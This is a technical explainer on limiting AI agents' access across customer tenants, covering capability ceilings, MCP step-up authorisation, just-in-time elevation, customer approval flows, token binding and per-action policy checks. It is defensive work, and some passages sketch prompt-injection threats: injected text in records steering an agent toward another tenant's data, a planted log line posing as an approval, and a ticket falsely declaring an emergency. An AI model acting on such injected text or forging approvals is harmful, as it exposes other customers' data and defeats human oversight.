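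When a task starts, the software that controls access takes the authority that three things have in common: the template, the person or system that started the task, and the agent service. It then applies the policies of the tenant and of whoever owns the data. The result is the task's capability ceiling:

ceiling = template ∩ principal's authority ∩ agent service's authority, subject to owner and tenant policies.

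Suppose the template allows an agent to read the bookings of two named hotels and write one occupancy report. Even if the manager may see bookings, payroll and maintenance records at forty hotels, and the agent service can read bookings anywhere, the ceiling is only the two hotels' bookings and the report. Cloudflare's own example is a nightly task that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers. Its ceiling lasts ten minutes, names the two ledgers, and fixes the tenant and the recipient of the result.

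Before each action, the harness freezes the complete request, including the tenant and the recipient, and checks it against the ceiling. It refuses any request outside the ceiling and otherwise executes exactly the version it checked. Renewing the task's credential doesn't add authority or extend the task's maximum lifetime.

If the agent then needs hotel B, it needs a newly authorised task in a fresh, isolated environment. A person can't approve adding hotel B to the running task. Cloudflare reserves human approval for creating or changing templates and for releasing high-risk actions that are already within the ceiling. A log of past activity can support a proposal to widen a template, but the change applies only to later tasks. Repeated refusals alone don't justify widening a template, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

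The rule is this strict because an agent that asks for hotel B's data has already read hotel A's records, and one of them may contain an injected instruction that prompted the request. Widening the running task would give hotel B's data to a model that still has that instruction in its context. A new task can start without it, as long as the dispatcher checks what it passes along. The protection is also lost if the running agent can start the new task and fill in the hotel itself, because a model would again be choosing the tenant.

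The Model Context Protocol handles a lack of authority differently, through what it calls step-up authorisation. If a client's token doesn't cover a request, the server refuses the request and lists the permissions, or scopes, it needs. The client then asks for a new token covering both these scopes and those it had already requested, and tries again. A client that can read hotel A and is refused at hotel B would therefore ask for access to both. The protocol recommends that clients acting for a user attempt this. The authorisation server involves the user "if necessary", so whether a person decides depends on how an organisation configures it.

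The Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains the protocol, explains that agents' tasks can run for a long time across several systems and may need more privileges as new information arrives. This fairly describes the missing-booking case. Cloudflare can accommodate the mechanism by letting a task start with a token narrower than its ceiling and step up to that ceiling, but not beyond it.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) describes a similar compromise. The user's grant sets a range of authority instead of a single level. The agent's active authority may rise within that range, but only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling, however good the agent's track record. The paper warns that the checks on increases within the range aren't a security control if the agent can fabricate the evidence they rely on, which leaves only the ceiling to protect against an attacker. A platform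 that includes hotel B in the ceiling "just in case" should therefore treat B's data as exposed from the start, even if the first token covers only A.

### Writing templates and restarting work

These designs move much of the difficulty to whoever writes the template. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) reports tests of credentials limited to a task by a list of permitted actions and resources, reviewed in advance. The model can't write or extend the list, and the service checks every request against it. But the researchers supplied the lists themselves, and they knew what each test task required. A platform often won't know that about a request a manager typed a minute ago.

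Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how well software can determine from a task's description which permissions the task needs. The data consisted of 600 tasks for an invented company, each labelled with the permissions it needed from a list of fifteen, such as reading a database or sending external email. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. The model left out at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks and granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples, the figures were 11% and 42%.

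Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for enforcing the limits in a real company. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a necessary permission, and precision had to be at least 0.90. Neither model met both at any of the six settings Noyan tried.

None of the fifteen permissions was access to another tenant, so these figures don't measure how often a hotel group's agents would need access to an unplanned hotel. They do suggest that a fixed ceiling will interrupt a noticeable share of ordinary work. At the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5, 110 of every 1,000 tasks would lack a permission they needed. In Noyan's setting, such a task either triggers a request to the user for the extra permission or fails. Cloudflare's rule would require a new task, and someone would have to authorise it and decide which of the old task's findings it may use. Cloudflare also requires protected data entering a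 new task to keep at least as strict a classification as before, unless an authorised step lowers it.

Noyan's results also show how much the interruptions reduce risk. Limiting an agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the excess risk of giving it all fifteen, weighted by how dangerous each permission is. Choosing permissions for each task as well raised this to 84.4%, though that figure is somewhat generous because it also counts permissions that the software wrongly removed. The software that chooses permissions is itself a language model. It runs before the agent starts, so a compromised agent can't influence it, but a poisoned task description can still make it grant too much.

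A template doesn't settle what to do when several people with different rights share one agent. Cloudflare gives the example of Alice, who is allowed to see revenue data, and Bob, who isn't. If the agent summarises a discussion using Alice's data and Bob then asks about it, a useful answer can leak what only Alice should see. The same problem would arise if one agent served the owners of two competing hotels. Cloudflare says it doesn't know of a widely deployed system that solves this end to end. Its own model assumes that each task has one effective authority, fixed before the task starts. A platform can run separate tasks for Alice and Bob, or limit a shared agent to what both are allowed to see. Either choice makes the agent less useful to people who want to work together.

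### Keeping elevated work with people

A stricter position is that agents should never receive elevated rights, even in a new task with tightly limited permissions. Bizzi's *Agent RBAC and excessive agency (LLM08)* describes this as one company's policy for agents that do work such as extracting invoices from email. When an accountant starts an agent, the agent receives the accountant's token and has no other identity. The token specifies one tenant, and the server filters every query by that tenant. There is no service that can give an agent more rights than its user has. Only people can change tenant settings, user accounts and database structure.

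Bizzi thinks this is worth the inconvenience to its operators because it limits the damage in the worst case. An attacker who takes over an accountant's agent can do what the accountant can do, but if an agent has rights across the platform, one injected instruction or bug can affect every customer. Scheduled jobs that run without a user get their own accounts with limited permissions, and Bizzi makes no exception for agents it trusts internally. The policy still depends on Bizzi's developers following it, since Bizzi relies on code review to keep anyone from adding a way to escalate privileges.

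Microsoft enforces part of this position in Entra. Nobody can assign an agent identity the Global Administrator or User Administrator role, and even an administrator can't consent to an agent having full control of all user accounts. But the roles still open to agents are more powerful than Microsoft's term for them, "lower privileged", suggests. They include Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, whose holders manage an organisation's email and shared files. Another is Customer Lockbox Access Approver, whose holders decide whether Microsoft's engineers may see the customer's data during a support case. An organisation could therefore let an agent approve cross-tenant access on its behalf.

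David C recommends a different rule with a similar result, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. The rule came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent that reads customer A's support ticket would keep only A's access, and so could not open customer B's logs. This is attractive for support work, where strangers write much of what the agent reads. Applied literally, though, the rule would disable the hotel manager's agent as soon as it read a guest's note, because a guest may not see other guests' bookings. An agent comparing two hotels would lose access to the second after reading text that belonged to the first, so the comparison would have to go back to separate tasks and fixed code, or to a person.

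People doing the work would still need access to many tenants. If a vendor's policy forbids an agent to check two hundred customers for a fault overnight, a technician has to do it and needs access to all two hundred tenants. The intruders that Microsoft described in 2021 used service providers' accounts with this kind of access to get into customers' tenants. A person is harder to misdirect with a line of text in a log file, but is also slower, and a tired technician can also open the wrong tenant.

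## Temporary elevation approved by a person

A technician may need to open any of two hundred tenants in a given month, but doesn't need access to all of them at once. Many companies therefore use just-in-time elevation, in which staff have little access by default, request more when a job needs it, and lose the extra access when the time runs out.

In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends that an agent start with a minimal role. When a task needs more access, the agent gets a temporary role, a short-lived token or approval for a single action, and it returns to the minimal role automatically when the task ends. The agent keeps the same identity throughout, and a named person is responsible for it.

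Microsoft's reason is that permissions otherwise grow. A team gives an agent a broad Reader role because that is quick. Later, the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so the team grants more access than it intended and rarely narrows it afterward. Microsoft warns that extra access described as temporary "becomes permanent access in practice" unless something enforces an end date.

Suppose an AI support agent is working for tenant A, whose nightly export has failed. According to A's logs, a shared export service handled a job for tenant B just before the failure. To find out whether B's job hit the same error, the agent needs to read one of B's tables, `export_errors`, which should take no more than fifteen minutes. The agent's normal credential covers only A.

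For example, an agent with standing access to 40 tenants throughout an eight-hour shift has 40 × 480 = 19,200 tenant-minutes of access. Temporary access to one tenant for 15 minutes is 15 tenant-minutes, or 1,280 times less. The vendor could approve a thousand such requests in a shift and still have less exposure by this measure.

Tenant-minutes don't measure risk, though, because an agent can copy an error table in seconds. Cutting the grant from 15 minutes to five would barely reduce what a manipulated agent could take. Limiting the grant to one table would reduce it much more. The time limit mainly helps when someone steals the credential or finds it in a log the next day. The system that issues these credentials can still issue one for any of the 40 tenants, so an attacker who takes over that system isn't limited to 15 minutes or to one table.

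### How vendors ask customers for access

Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management (PIM) applies just-in-time elevation to an organisation's own staff. An administrator makes someone eligible for a role without giving them the role. That person activates the role for a set period when they need it, and the organisation can require a reason and a second person's approval.

Azure Customer Lockbox lets customers approve or reject a Microsoft engineer's request to see their data. Microsoft says the process normally starts with a support ticket. An engineer who can't solve the problem with standard tools asks an internal service for more access. The service checks the scope of the resource, how the engineer signed in and the level of permission, and its rules may also require a Microsoft manager's approval. If the engineer needs direct access to customer data, the customer's approver then receives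 an email, signs in to the Azure portal, and can open the original ticket for context before deciding. Approval lasts for the period stated in the request. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access.

Microsoft's *Introduction to Customer Lockbox* describes a similar process for Microsoft 365. The engineer's request includes the customer's tenant name, the ticket number and the estimated time needed. A Microsoft support manager must approve the request before the customer sees it.

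Google's equivalent is Access Approval. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, Google cryptographically signs each request to protect its integrity, and customers can revoke an active approval at any time. The sample in Google Cloud's *Anatomy of an Access Approval request* is much broader than the request for B's error table. It covers a whole project for five days and gives a support case number as the reason. Approving access to a storage bucket also approves access to every file in it. The documented fields include the country where the Google employee works, but not the employee's name or what they will do with the data.

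A customer may accept a broader access request from a Google employee, who has an employment contract and can explain their actions afterwards. An agent that has just read a support ticket from a stranger should make a narrower one.

Approval also slows support down. Google Cloud warns that response times may increase dramatically and that its service-level commitments don't cover disruption caused by using Access Approval. It advises customers not to turn the feature on for projects that need high availability and quick support.

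Two just-in-time systems can interfere with each other. Azure recognises only approvers who already had the role when Lockbox started processing a request, so someone who is eligible for the Owner role through PIM but activates it after the request arrives can't approve that request. Azure also lets a customer assign the approver's role to software through a service principal, so a customer who wants a person to decide has to check who or what holds the role.

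### What the request must contain

Support engineers can fill gaps in a vague request from their own knowledge of the case, but an agent's request should contain everything the approver needs. The platform should also record where each value in it came from.

| Field | Value in the example | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The support agent | The agent's own credential |
| Initiating person | The support engineer who started the task | The engineer's verified login |
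| Working tenant | A | The credential for the current task |
| Target tenant | B | Proposed by the agent, checked against the platform's list of tenants |
| Resource | The table `export_errors` | Proposed by the agent, described by the platform |
| Operation | Read | Proposed by the agent, from a fixed list |
| Reason | B's export may have hit the same error | Written by the agent and labelled as its claim |
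| Duration | 15 minutes | Proposed by the agent, up to a maximum set by policy |

If the model could write the first three values, an injected instruction could make the agent request access in another engineer's name or hide which customer the work was for. The model can propose the other values because the approver will see them, but the platform should supply the description of the table, since a model could call a table of customer addresses a "diagnostic table".

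In OAuth, the standard behind most tokens of this kind, scopes are usually short strings such as `files:read`, which are a poor way to describe one table in one tenant for 15 minutes. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, specify a structured alternative. The client sends an object whose type determines which fields it may contain. For tenant B, the object could look like this:

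```
{
  "type": "tenant_elevation",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "identifier": "export_errors",
  "working_tenant": "A",
  "target_tenant": "B",
  "reason": "Check for the error that stopped A's export",
  "duration_seconds": 900
}
```

The first three fields come from the standard, and the vendor would define the others. The object has no fields for the agent or the engineer because their tokens identify them. The authorisation server must refuse an object with unknown fields, so a request with an invented field such as `include_linked_tables` fails.

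Approvers and developers need to be careful with lists. If one object lists read and write as actions, and errors and schedules as types of data, it covers both actions on both types. An agent that only needs to read errors and write schedules has to send two objects, one for each type of data.

### Reaching the approver outside the conversation

The harness should send the request to an approval service, which looks up tenant B's approvers in its own records. The model receives only a result showing whether the request succeeded. The agent shouldn't carry the request to the approver or bring back the answer, because if approvals arrived as text in the model's context, a line in a log file reading "B's administrator has approved this" could pass for a real approval.

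Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, specify a protocol that can do much of this, usually called CIBA. It separates the device on which someone uses an application from the device on which someone logs in and consents. Curity's *Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) Flow* sets out the steps, which would work as follows for tenant B:

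1. The harness sends the request to the authorisation server, which immediately returns a transaction identifier.
2. B's administrator receives a prompt on a phone, logs in there and makes a decision.
3. Meanwhile the harness keeps asking the server for the result. The server answers that the decision is still pending, or returns a token if the administrator has approved.

A CIBA request can include the structured object above, but the protocol needs some adapting. It normally issues a token for the person who approves, which would have the agent act as B's administrator. The vendor wants the agent to act for the support engineer, with a record that B's administrator agreed. The vendor can treat the CIBA result as proof of approval and issue the agent's credential in a separate step.

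According to WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), an MCP server can also pause a tool call and send the user to a web page that the client application can't inspect. The server must then check who opened the page. Otherwise an attacker could start an approval, send the link to someone with more authority, and benefit from that person's consent. In tenant B's case, the user is a support engineer employed by the vendor, so the approval service itself has to send the link to B's administrator.

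WorkOS, which sells login software, also wants proof that the approver is present now. It gives the example of an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database, using a token that the user authorised three hours earlier. The token is valid and has the right scope, but there may be nobody at the desk. An OAuth extension lets a server demand a recent login, but MCP hasn't adopted it. WorkOS therefore recommends that developers require a fresh login on their own approval page. A fresh login matters more for agents than for an application that someone is using, because an agent can run overnight on a login from the previous afternoon.

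The content of an approval request matters as much as where the approver reads it. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes an authorisation protocol for agents in which a "person server" represents the user and handles consent. Its consent screen must visibly distinguish between information from the service that holds the data and information from the agent. For example, the service would supply the description of `export_errors`, and the agent would supply its reason for reading it. The person server must not base its decision only on the agent's claims if the service has supplied information about the same operation.

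Hardt also lets the approver ask questions. B's administrator might ask why the agent needs the whole table, and the agent could answer or replace its request with a narrower one. The replacement must keep the same service, person and tenant, so the agent can't switch to a different customer partway through. Hardt recommends a limit of five rounds and treats the answers as untrusted text, since an agent that has read a malicious ticket could write a persuasive reply.

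### Holding the agent to what tenant B approved

An agent could get approval for one request and then try to use that approval for another. To prevent this, WorkOS recommends tying each approval to a hash of the exact arguments. A hash is a short value computed from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the hash. The harness computes the hash when it sends the request to B, stores it with the decision, and computes it again just before execution. If the agent has replaced `export_errors` with `customers`, the hashes differ and the harness refuses the call. WorkOS also advises that each approval work only once and expire quickly.

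The vendor has to choose what to freeze. One option is a complete query, such as all export errors between 02:00 and 03:00. B's administrator then knows exactly which rows the agent will read, but the agent needs a second approval if those rows show that the problem began at 01:50.

Alternatively, the vendor can freeze only the limits of the grant (read-only access, one table, 15 minutes) and check each query against them. This suits an investigation better, but it also lets the agent read the entire table, including errors that have nothing to do with A's export. For deleting or exporting data, freezing the complete request is better, because these actions rarely need improvisation and can be impossible to undo.

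Cloudflare also limits each approval to a specific resource, scope and lifetime. But an approval can't widen the scope of a running task, so the agent would need a newly authorised task to access tenant B's table.

An agent may ask for something close to what B has already approved. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that there is no standard way to tell whether one structured request covers another, because the fields mean different things in different interfaces. Write permission might include read permission in one system but not in another. Unless the vendor has defined the comparison for its own request type, it is safest to send any changed request back to the approver.

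### Issuing the credential

After B's administrator approves the request, the authorisation server issues a second credential for B's table and leaves the agent's credential for A unchanged. When the second credential expires, the agent returns to its baseline access without anyone having to remove a permission.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) specifies how a client can trade one token for another. The harness sends a subject token, which represents the person it is acting for (the support engineer in the example), and an actor token, which represents the agent (the support agent). It also specifies where it will use the new token and the access it is requesting. The server validates both tokens and applies its own policy. The standard doesn't include a check for B's approval, so the vendor has to build that into the policy.

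The new token can represent either impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, it identifies only the engineer, so B's systems can't tell the agent from the engineer. Under delegation, it identifies the engineer as its subject and the agent in a field called `act`, short for actor. If the support agent hands the job to a second agent, the field can contain a chain of both. Delegation is the better choice for cross-tenant work, because a tenant that has agreed to let an agent in should be able to see when an agent is acting. The standard lets the server decide which kind of token to issue.

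Jones and colleagues also warn that a token requested for several services and several scopes carries every scope at every service. If the platform treats tenants A and B as separate services, and the harness requests one token for both with read and write scopes, the agent can write to B's data even if it only needs to read it. A separate read-only token for B avoids this.

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) is a standard that binds a token to a cryptographic key. The harness keeps the key away from the model and signs a proof with it for each request, so someone who steals only the token can't use it.

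Cloudflare points out that a DPoP proof covers the type of request and the address it goes to, but not the body, the query parameters or the tool's arguments. If the vendor's database service receives every query at the same address, with the table's name in the body, a valid proof can accompany a query for either `export_errors` or `customers`, so the service still has to compare each query with the access listed in the token. Under Hardt's protocol, the harness also signs the content of requests. The signature shows that the content hasn't changed since then, but not that B's administrator approved it.

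### Expiry and early revocation

The 15 minutes should start when the server issues the credential. Google's sample request instead sets its end time when the request is made, so waiting for the customer shortens the grant. This matters little for a five-day grant, but a 15-minute grant could expire before B's administrator finds the email. An unused approval should also expire, or the agent could start its 15 minutes days later.

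Hardt's protocol has no refresh tokens, which in ordinary OAuth let a client obtain new access without asking the user again. When access expires, the agent has to return to the service that holds the data, and that service can reduce or refuse access under its current policy. Token exchange normally doesn't produce a refresh token either, but a server can issue one, so the vendor should turn that option off for elevations.

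Someone has to decide what happens to a query that is still running when the grant expires. With a fifteen-minute grant, a query that starts in the fourteenth minute may still be running in the sixteenth. If the service checks the credential only at the start, the query finishes and the agent gets the rows. That is harmless for a small error table, but for a large export the service should stop the query when the grant ends.

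B's administrator may also withdraw consent after five minutes. Revoking the token the harness exchanged won't necessarily revoke the new one, because Jones and colleagues don't require revocation to carry over. Many services also check a signed token without asking the server that issued it, so they would accept a revoked one until it expires.

The vendor can enforce a revocation in two ways. Its services can check the approval on every request, which stops access immediately but makes every request depend on the approval system. Alternatively, the server can issue one-minute tokens and renew them only while the approval stands, so access can continue for up to a minute after a revocation. Microsoft's guidance favours checking authorisation at every service on every call. It also advises organisations to practise disabling an agent, since an untested revocation control may leave tokens active.

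### MCP step-up and the unfinished drafts

Step-up authorisation in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can start a temporary elevation, but it doesn't return the agent to its baseline access afterwards. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) allows the server to use a call's arguments to determine which scopes to require, so a request for tenant B's table could require a scope that covers only that table.

The agent's next request can restore access that has expired, because the client is supposed to request its earlier scopes again. Suppose the agent's access to B ends at 10:15, and at 10:40 the agent needs permission to update A's ticket. A client that follows the rule requests access to both the ticket and B's table. The authorisation server has to identify the grant for B as temporary and leave it out. A server that treats earlier consent as permanent would restore the access without anyone's approval.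 Giving the agent a separate token for B, outside the step-up process, avoids the problem.

Client applications don't always support step-up consent. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (February 2026), a user of the code editor Cursor reported that the editor gave no way to approve a missing scope during a session, so the user had to log out completely and go through consent again. This is one report about one version, but it shows why a vendor should test its client applications before relying on step-up consent.

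Token exchange, rich authorisation requests, DPoP and CIBA are finished specifications, but the newer proposals for agents are unfinished. AAuth is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes most internet standards. Revision 11, dated 25 September 2026, expires on 29 March 2027, and Hardt may still change the proposal substantially.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposed a consistent way to write the `act` field across different kinds of token, because the existing standards don't provide one. That revision expired on 1 November. Until something like it becomes a standard, the vendor and its customers have to agree on how their systems will read the field. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) would let a server return a structured description of what a refused request was missing. Such a description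 suits a request for access to one table better than MCP's list of scopes does.

*AI Agent Authorization* (2026) combines existing OAuth extensions instead of inventing a new mechanism. Its March draft expired in September, but the approach is sensible for a vendor that has to build now. The finished standards and the vendor's own approval policy can together meet all of tenant B's needs.

### Who may approve

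A hotel manager with authority over both hotels can approve the agent's access, since the only open question is whether the current task needs it. A second person's approval would add little when the agent is only reading occupancy figures. If the hotels have different owners, and the management contracts don't let the manager use one owner's data in work for the other, the owner of the hotel whose data the agent would read has to approve.

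When platform staff request access, the approver should work for the customer whose data the agent will read. Azure sends a request for particular resources to the owner of the subscription that contains them, or to someone with a dedicated approver role. According to Microsoft's Lockbox documentation, requests that cover the customer's Entra tenant need approval from a Global Administrator. Topedia's *New admin role in Microsoft Entra* (2026) reports a new role that should let a customer delegate these decisions without giving the approver such broad powers. A manager at the vendor can review requests first and reject bad ones, but can't consent on the customer's behalf.

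The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limits which personal data a tenant can authorise a vendor to read. Under the GDPR, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A business software vendor is usually a processor for each of its customers. Article 28 requires the contract between them to limit the processor to the controller's documented instructions, except where the law requires otherwise. A support ticket from tenant A is an instruction about A's data, so it can't authorise the vendor to read personal data that it holds for tenant B. This restriction can apply to error tables, which often contain names or email addresses.

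However, B's contract can instruct the vendor in advance to investigate faults in the shared service, so Article 28 doesn't require a separate approval for each access. That instruction could cover reading B's error table, but it is much less likely to cover copying B's rows into A's ticket. If a processor decides to use the data for a new purpose, the GDPR treats it as a controller for that use, with a controller's legal duties. The vendor also needs B's written authorisation, specific or general, before it brings in another processor, which would normally include an outside company that runs the agent's model on B's personal data.

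At a managed service provider, a manager can approve individual uses of elevated access within the terms the client has already agreed to. If client B has agreed that the provider may read its logs to maintain B's systems, the provider's manager can approve a 15-minute activation for that purpose. Reading the same logs to help client A goes beyond the agreement, so B has to decide whether to allow it.

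FSI-CopilotGov's *Cross-Tenant Agent Federation (MCP and Entra Agent ID)*, part of a governance framework for financial firms, recommends that a firm keep a register of every outside tenant with which its agents have a relationship. For each relationship, the register lists an owner, the types of data involved and the conditions for ending it. The approval service could use this register to look up whom to ask. The document also recommends that an administrator in the receiving tenant approve agents written elsewhere before anyone installs them, but approving an installation does not approve each later use of the agent's access.

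Both tenants need to consent when information moves in both directions. B has to agree to let the agent read its data, and separately to any disclosure of what the agent finds. A has to consent if the request would reveal something confidential about A to B. The reason in the sample request does this, because it reveals that A is a customer and that its export failed. Azure's approvers can safely read the original support ticket because their own organisation opened it, but B's administrator shouldn't be able to read A's ticket.

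The vendor can avoid asking A by giving B a more general reason, such as "a fault affecting another customer's export", and keeping A's identity in its own records. B's administrator then has less information to decide with. If A and B are competitors, that is probably still the right compromise, and the vendor can offer to return only a yes or no about whether the same error occurred. In one arrangement of Hardt's protocol, the agent's person server works with an access server that applies the policy of the service holding the data. This could represent two separate decisions, but the vendor would still have to connect each server to the right customer.

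### Emergency access

Most systems that require approval have an emergency route for when no approver is available, for example if the export service starts corrupting data while B's administrator is asleep. This is called break-glass access, after the glass over a fire alarm.

Azure doesn't send a Lockbox request when Microsoft has to act urgently to restore a service, prevent the loss of customer data or investigate a security incident. Microsoft says such events are rare and mostly don't require access to customer data. Azure also doesn't send one when an engineer sees customer data by accident during other troubleshooting, or when an outside authority makes a legal demand for data. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analysis firm, tells customers that Microsoft can bypass Lockbox for emergency or legal reasons.

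In an urgent outage, Google can approve its own request, which then appears in the customer's history with the status "auto-approved". Google turns automatic approval off for certain workloads with stricter controls on data location. Customers can also require approvals to be signed with a key they manage. Google's approach is better for customers because they can find emergency access in the same list as ordinary requests, although they still learn of it too late to refuse.

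A vendor that runs agents should agree on emergency conditions with its customers beforehand and have a person declare the emergency. If the agent could declare one, an attacker would only have to write "production outage, act immediately" in a ticket to get past B's administrator. The emergency credential can otherwise work like the normal one, limited to the affected tables and expiring after a short time, with immediate notice to every tenant whose data the agent can reach.

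The failed export isn't an emergency of this kind. If B's administrator doesn't answer, the agent should continue with A's own logs and tell the support engineer what it couldn't check.

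## Automated decisions on each action

An agent that makes one request in an afternoon can wait for tenant B's administrator to approve it, but waiting is impractical when a vendor runs thousands of agents that each need to open several tables a minute. Human approval would be the slowest step, and many reviewers would start approving requests without reading them. Software can instead decide on each action as it happens and involve a person only when something looks wrong.

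AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* accepts that people will always have a role in critical operations, but warns that relying on people as the main control leads to approval fatigue. Valente and Zalewski base their argument on volume, saying that Google's older systems are straining to authorise tens of millions of machine actions per second. Valente later recalled that checking every action had seemed like overkill until Google had hundreds of thousands of workers and millions of agents.

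To decide whether to allow each action, AWS checks it against written rules, while Google also uses AI to judge whether the action makes sense.

### The four parts of Beyond Zero

BeyondCorp, Google's 2014 security model, based trust on the user's identity and device instead of the network a request came from, but it still granted access one application at a time. Beyond Zero, which has four components, makes a separate decision for each action on each resource, such as reading one document.

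AI builds a model of who works on what from personnel records, project systems and past usage. The model covers each person's or agent's role, the sensitivity of each piece of data, and current work assignments. Most of this reasoning has to happen beforehand, because a user opening a file can't wait for it. The software therefore stores its conclusions as fixed attributes, such as that someone's current assignment needs data from "Customers A, B and C only".

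Google collects server logs, signals from employees' devices and, for agents, the prompts, plans and tool calls. This data lets the software compare what an agent is doing with what its user asked for.

Static rules set a baseline for every action, and a reasoning engine adds friction when an action looks unusual or risky. Quick checks use stored attributes, for example to stop a support worker from opening a VIP's data. Slower analysis looks for patterns, such as a person opening 500% more files than their peers. The engine then allows, denies or challenges the action, and its decision also affects later ones, even in other applications.

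A challenge is a request for more evidence, such as a written reason, a touch of a security key or a manager's approval. A containment removes some or all of a person's access, sometimes until the security team has interviewed them.

Valente and Zalewski describe an administrator who looks up basic facts about a system that any experienced colleague would know. The software records this as a sign of risk. When the administrator's account then performs a rapid series of high-risk operations, the software stops the operations and requires the user to touch a security key, in case someone has stolen the password.

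### From SalesGenie to tenants

In the paper's main example, an internal agent called SalesGenie, which is authorized to read sales reports, tries to query a strategic planning document in Google Drive. BeyondCorp would allow the query because the agent and its user both have valid identities and machines, and permission to read sales reports.

Beyond Zero takes more into account. The user works only on financial services accounts in the Northeast, and has recently tried to open other things unrelated to that work. The document is in the highest confidentiality tier, and usually only the strategy and finance teams open it. A policy requires a valid work assignment for data in that tier, and the user doesn't have one.

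The system challenges the user to confirm that they intended the agent's access, and then to get approval from the team that owns the document. In the example, the user fails these challenges, a slower analysis examines a larger set of their actions, and the system contains the user. Valente and Zalewski expect software to make the vast majority of containment decisions without human review.

The rule that stops SalesGenie is an ordinary written one. AI supplies the facts it depends on, which are how sensitive the document is and what the user is working on.

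The paper is about one company's own data and doesn't discuss tenants on a shared platform, but work assignments could apply to tenants too. Suppose a vendor's ticketing system assigns a support engineer to tenant A's failed export, and the engineer's agent then requests tenant B's `export_errors` table. A check of the engineer's entitlement alone would allow the read, but no assignment covers B, so the software issues a challenge. The engineer confirms that the agent should read the table, and B's administrator, representing the data's owner, approves or refuses.

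For this to work, the assignment has to be tied to the task as well as the engineer, because one engineer may work for customers A, B and C in the same week. The vendor also needs to be careful about where assignments come from. Google's software extracts them from company records, but a vendor's customers write their own support tickets. If A writes "tenant B's job broke our export" and the software infers that the assignment now includes B, A's ticket has extended the agent's access to B. Taking the tenant from the account that opened the ticket would be safer.

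### Written rules for each tool call

AWS puts a gateway between the agent and its tools, and checks every call there against rules written in Cedar, an authorisation language. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the service's general release in March. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that the gateway refuses any call that no rule permits, and that a rule forbidding a call overrides any that permit it.

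Cedar rules can use both the claims in the user's signed token and the arguments the model writes. For example, a rule can keep an agent within tenant A by requiring the tenant in the arguments to match the tenant in the token.

The same request always gets the same answer under the same rules. Cedar has no loops or memory, so software can also analyse the rules mathematically. In an AWS example, a discount rule has an exception for limited-edition products, and a developer adds a condition to that exception. The change looks like a restriction but lets more orders through, including one for 73 limited-edition items. The analysis shows that the new rule is more permissive. A vendor could run this comparison before changing a policy to see whether the new version would allow more cross-tenant calls.

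Because Cedar has no memory, a rule can't look back to see whether B approved a request ten minutes ago. AWS therefore created Dogwood, an extended version of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier events in a session. In AWS's *Temporal policies*, a sample rule lets an agent sell shares only if a matching approval occurred in the previous hour. The following rule adapts that pattern to tenant B's table:

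```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Support___read_table",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1m
  AgentCore::Action::"Support___check_grant"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.tenant: context.input.tenant,
    input.table: context.input.table,
    output.active: true
  }
};
```

The vendor would have to write `check_grant`, a tool that queries the approval service to check whether this agent has a valid grant for a given tenant and table. The rule permits a read only if the tool has confirmed a grant for the same tenant and table within the last minute. If the model tries to read from tenant C or from B's `customers` table instead, there is no matching confirmation and the gateway rejects the call.

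The window lasts only a minute because it starts when the tool responds, not when B approves. With a 15-minute window, an agent that checked in the fourteenth minute of a 15-minute grant could keep reading until the twenty-ninth. With a one-minute window, the harness has to repeat the check as the agent works. The vendor also needs a separate rule permitting `check_grant` itself, because the session records a refused call as an error, not a response, as AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* explains.

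The caller supplies the session identifier, so an agent that controls it can start a new session with an empty history. This is harmless under this rule, because the agent only loses its record of the grant. But if another rule limits an agent to three cross-tenant reads an hour, a new session resets the count, so the harness should set the identifier.

AWS's history-based rules also require the gateway and all its targets to be in the same AWS account and region, so they don't suit a platform that gives each tenant its own account. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's mathematical analysis can't be applied to rules that use history. Such rules also need a trustworthy event log that never exposes one tenant's history to another.

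### Whose rules, and how well they work

On a shared platform, the vendor and the tenant may both want to write rules. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) proposes that only the owner of the data can create permission. An agent's builder can add rules that narrow this permission but can't widen it. If a shared platform used this approach, tenant B would set the limits for its own data, and the vendor could restrict its support agent further. The paper's system can also hold a call until someone outside the agent decides whether to allow it.

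A prototype was tested on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow with four models, over 3,621 trials. A failure meant that protected data entered the agent's context, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the failure rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2%.

The agents also fulfilled fewer requests, 60.9% compared with 79.1% before. This drop overstates the loss of useful work, because some of the requests fulfilled earlier involved leaks. The share of trials in which an agent did permitted work without a leak rose by an estimated 21.8 percentage points.

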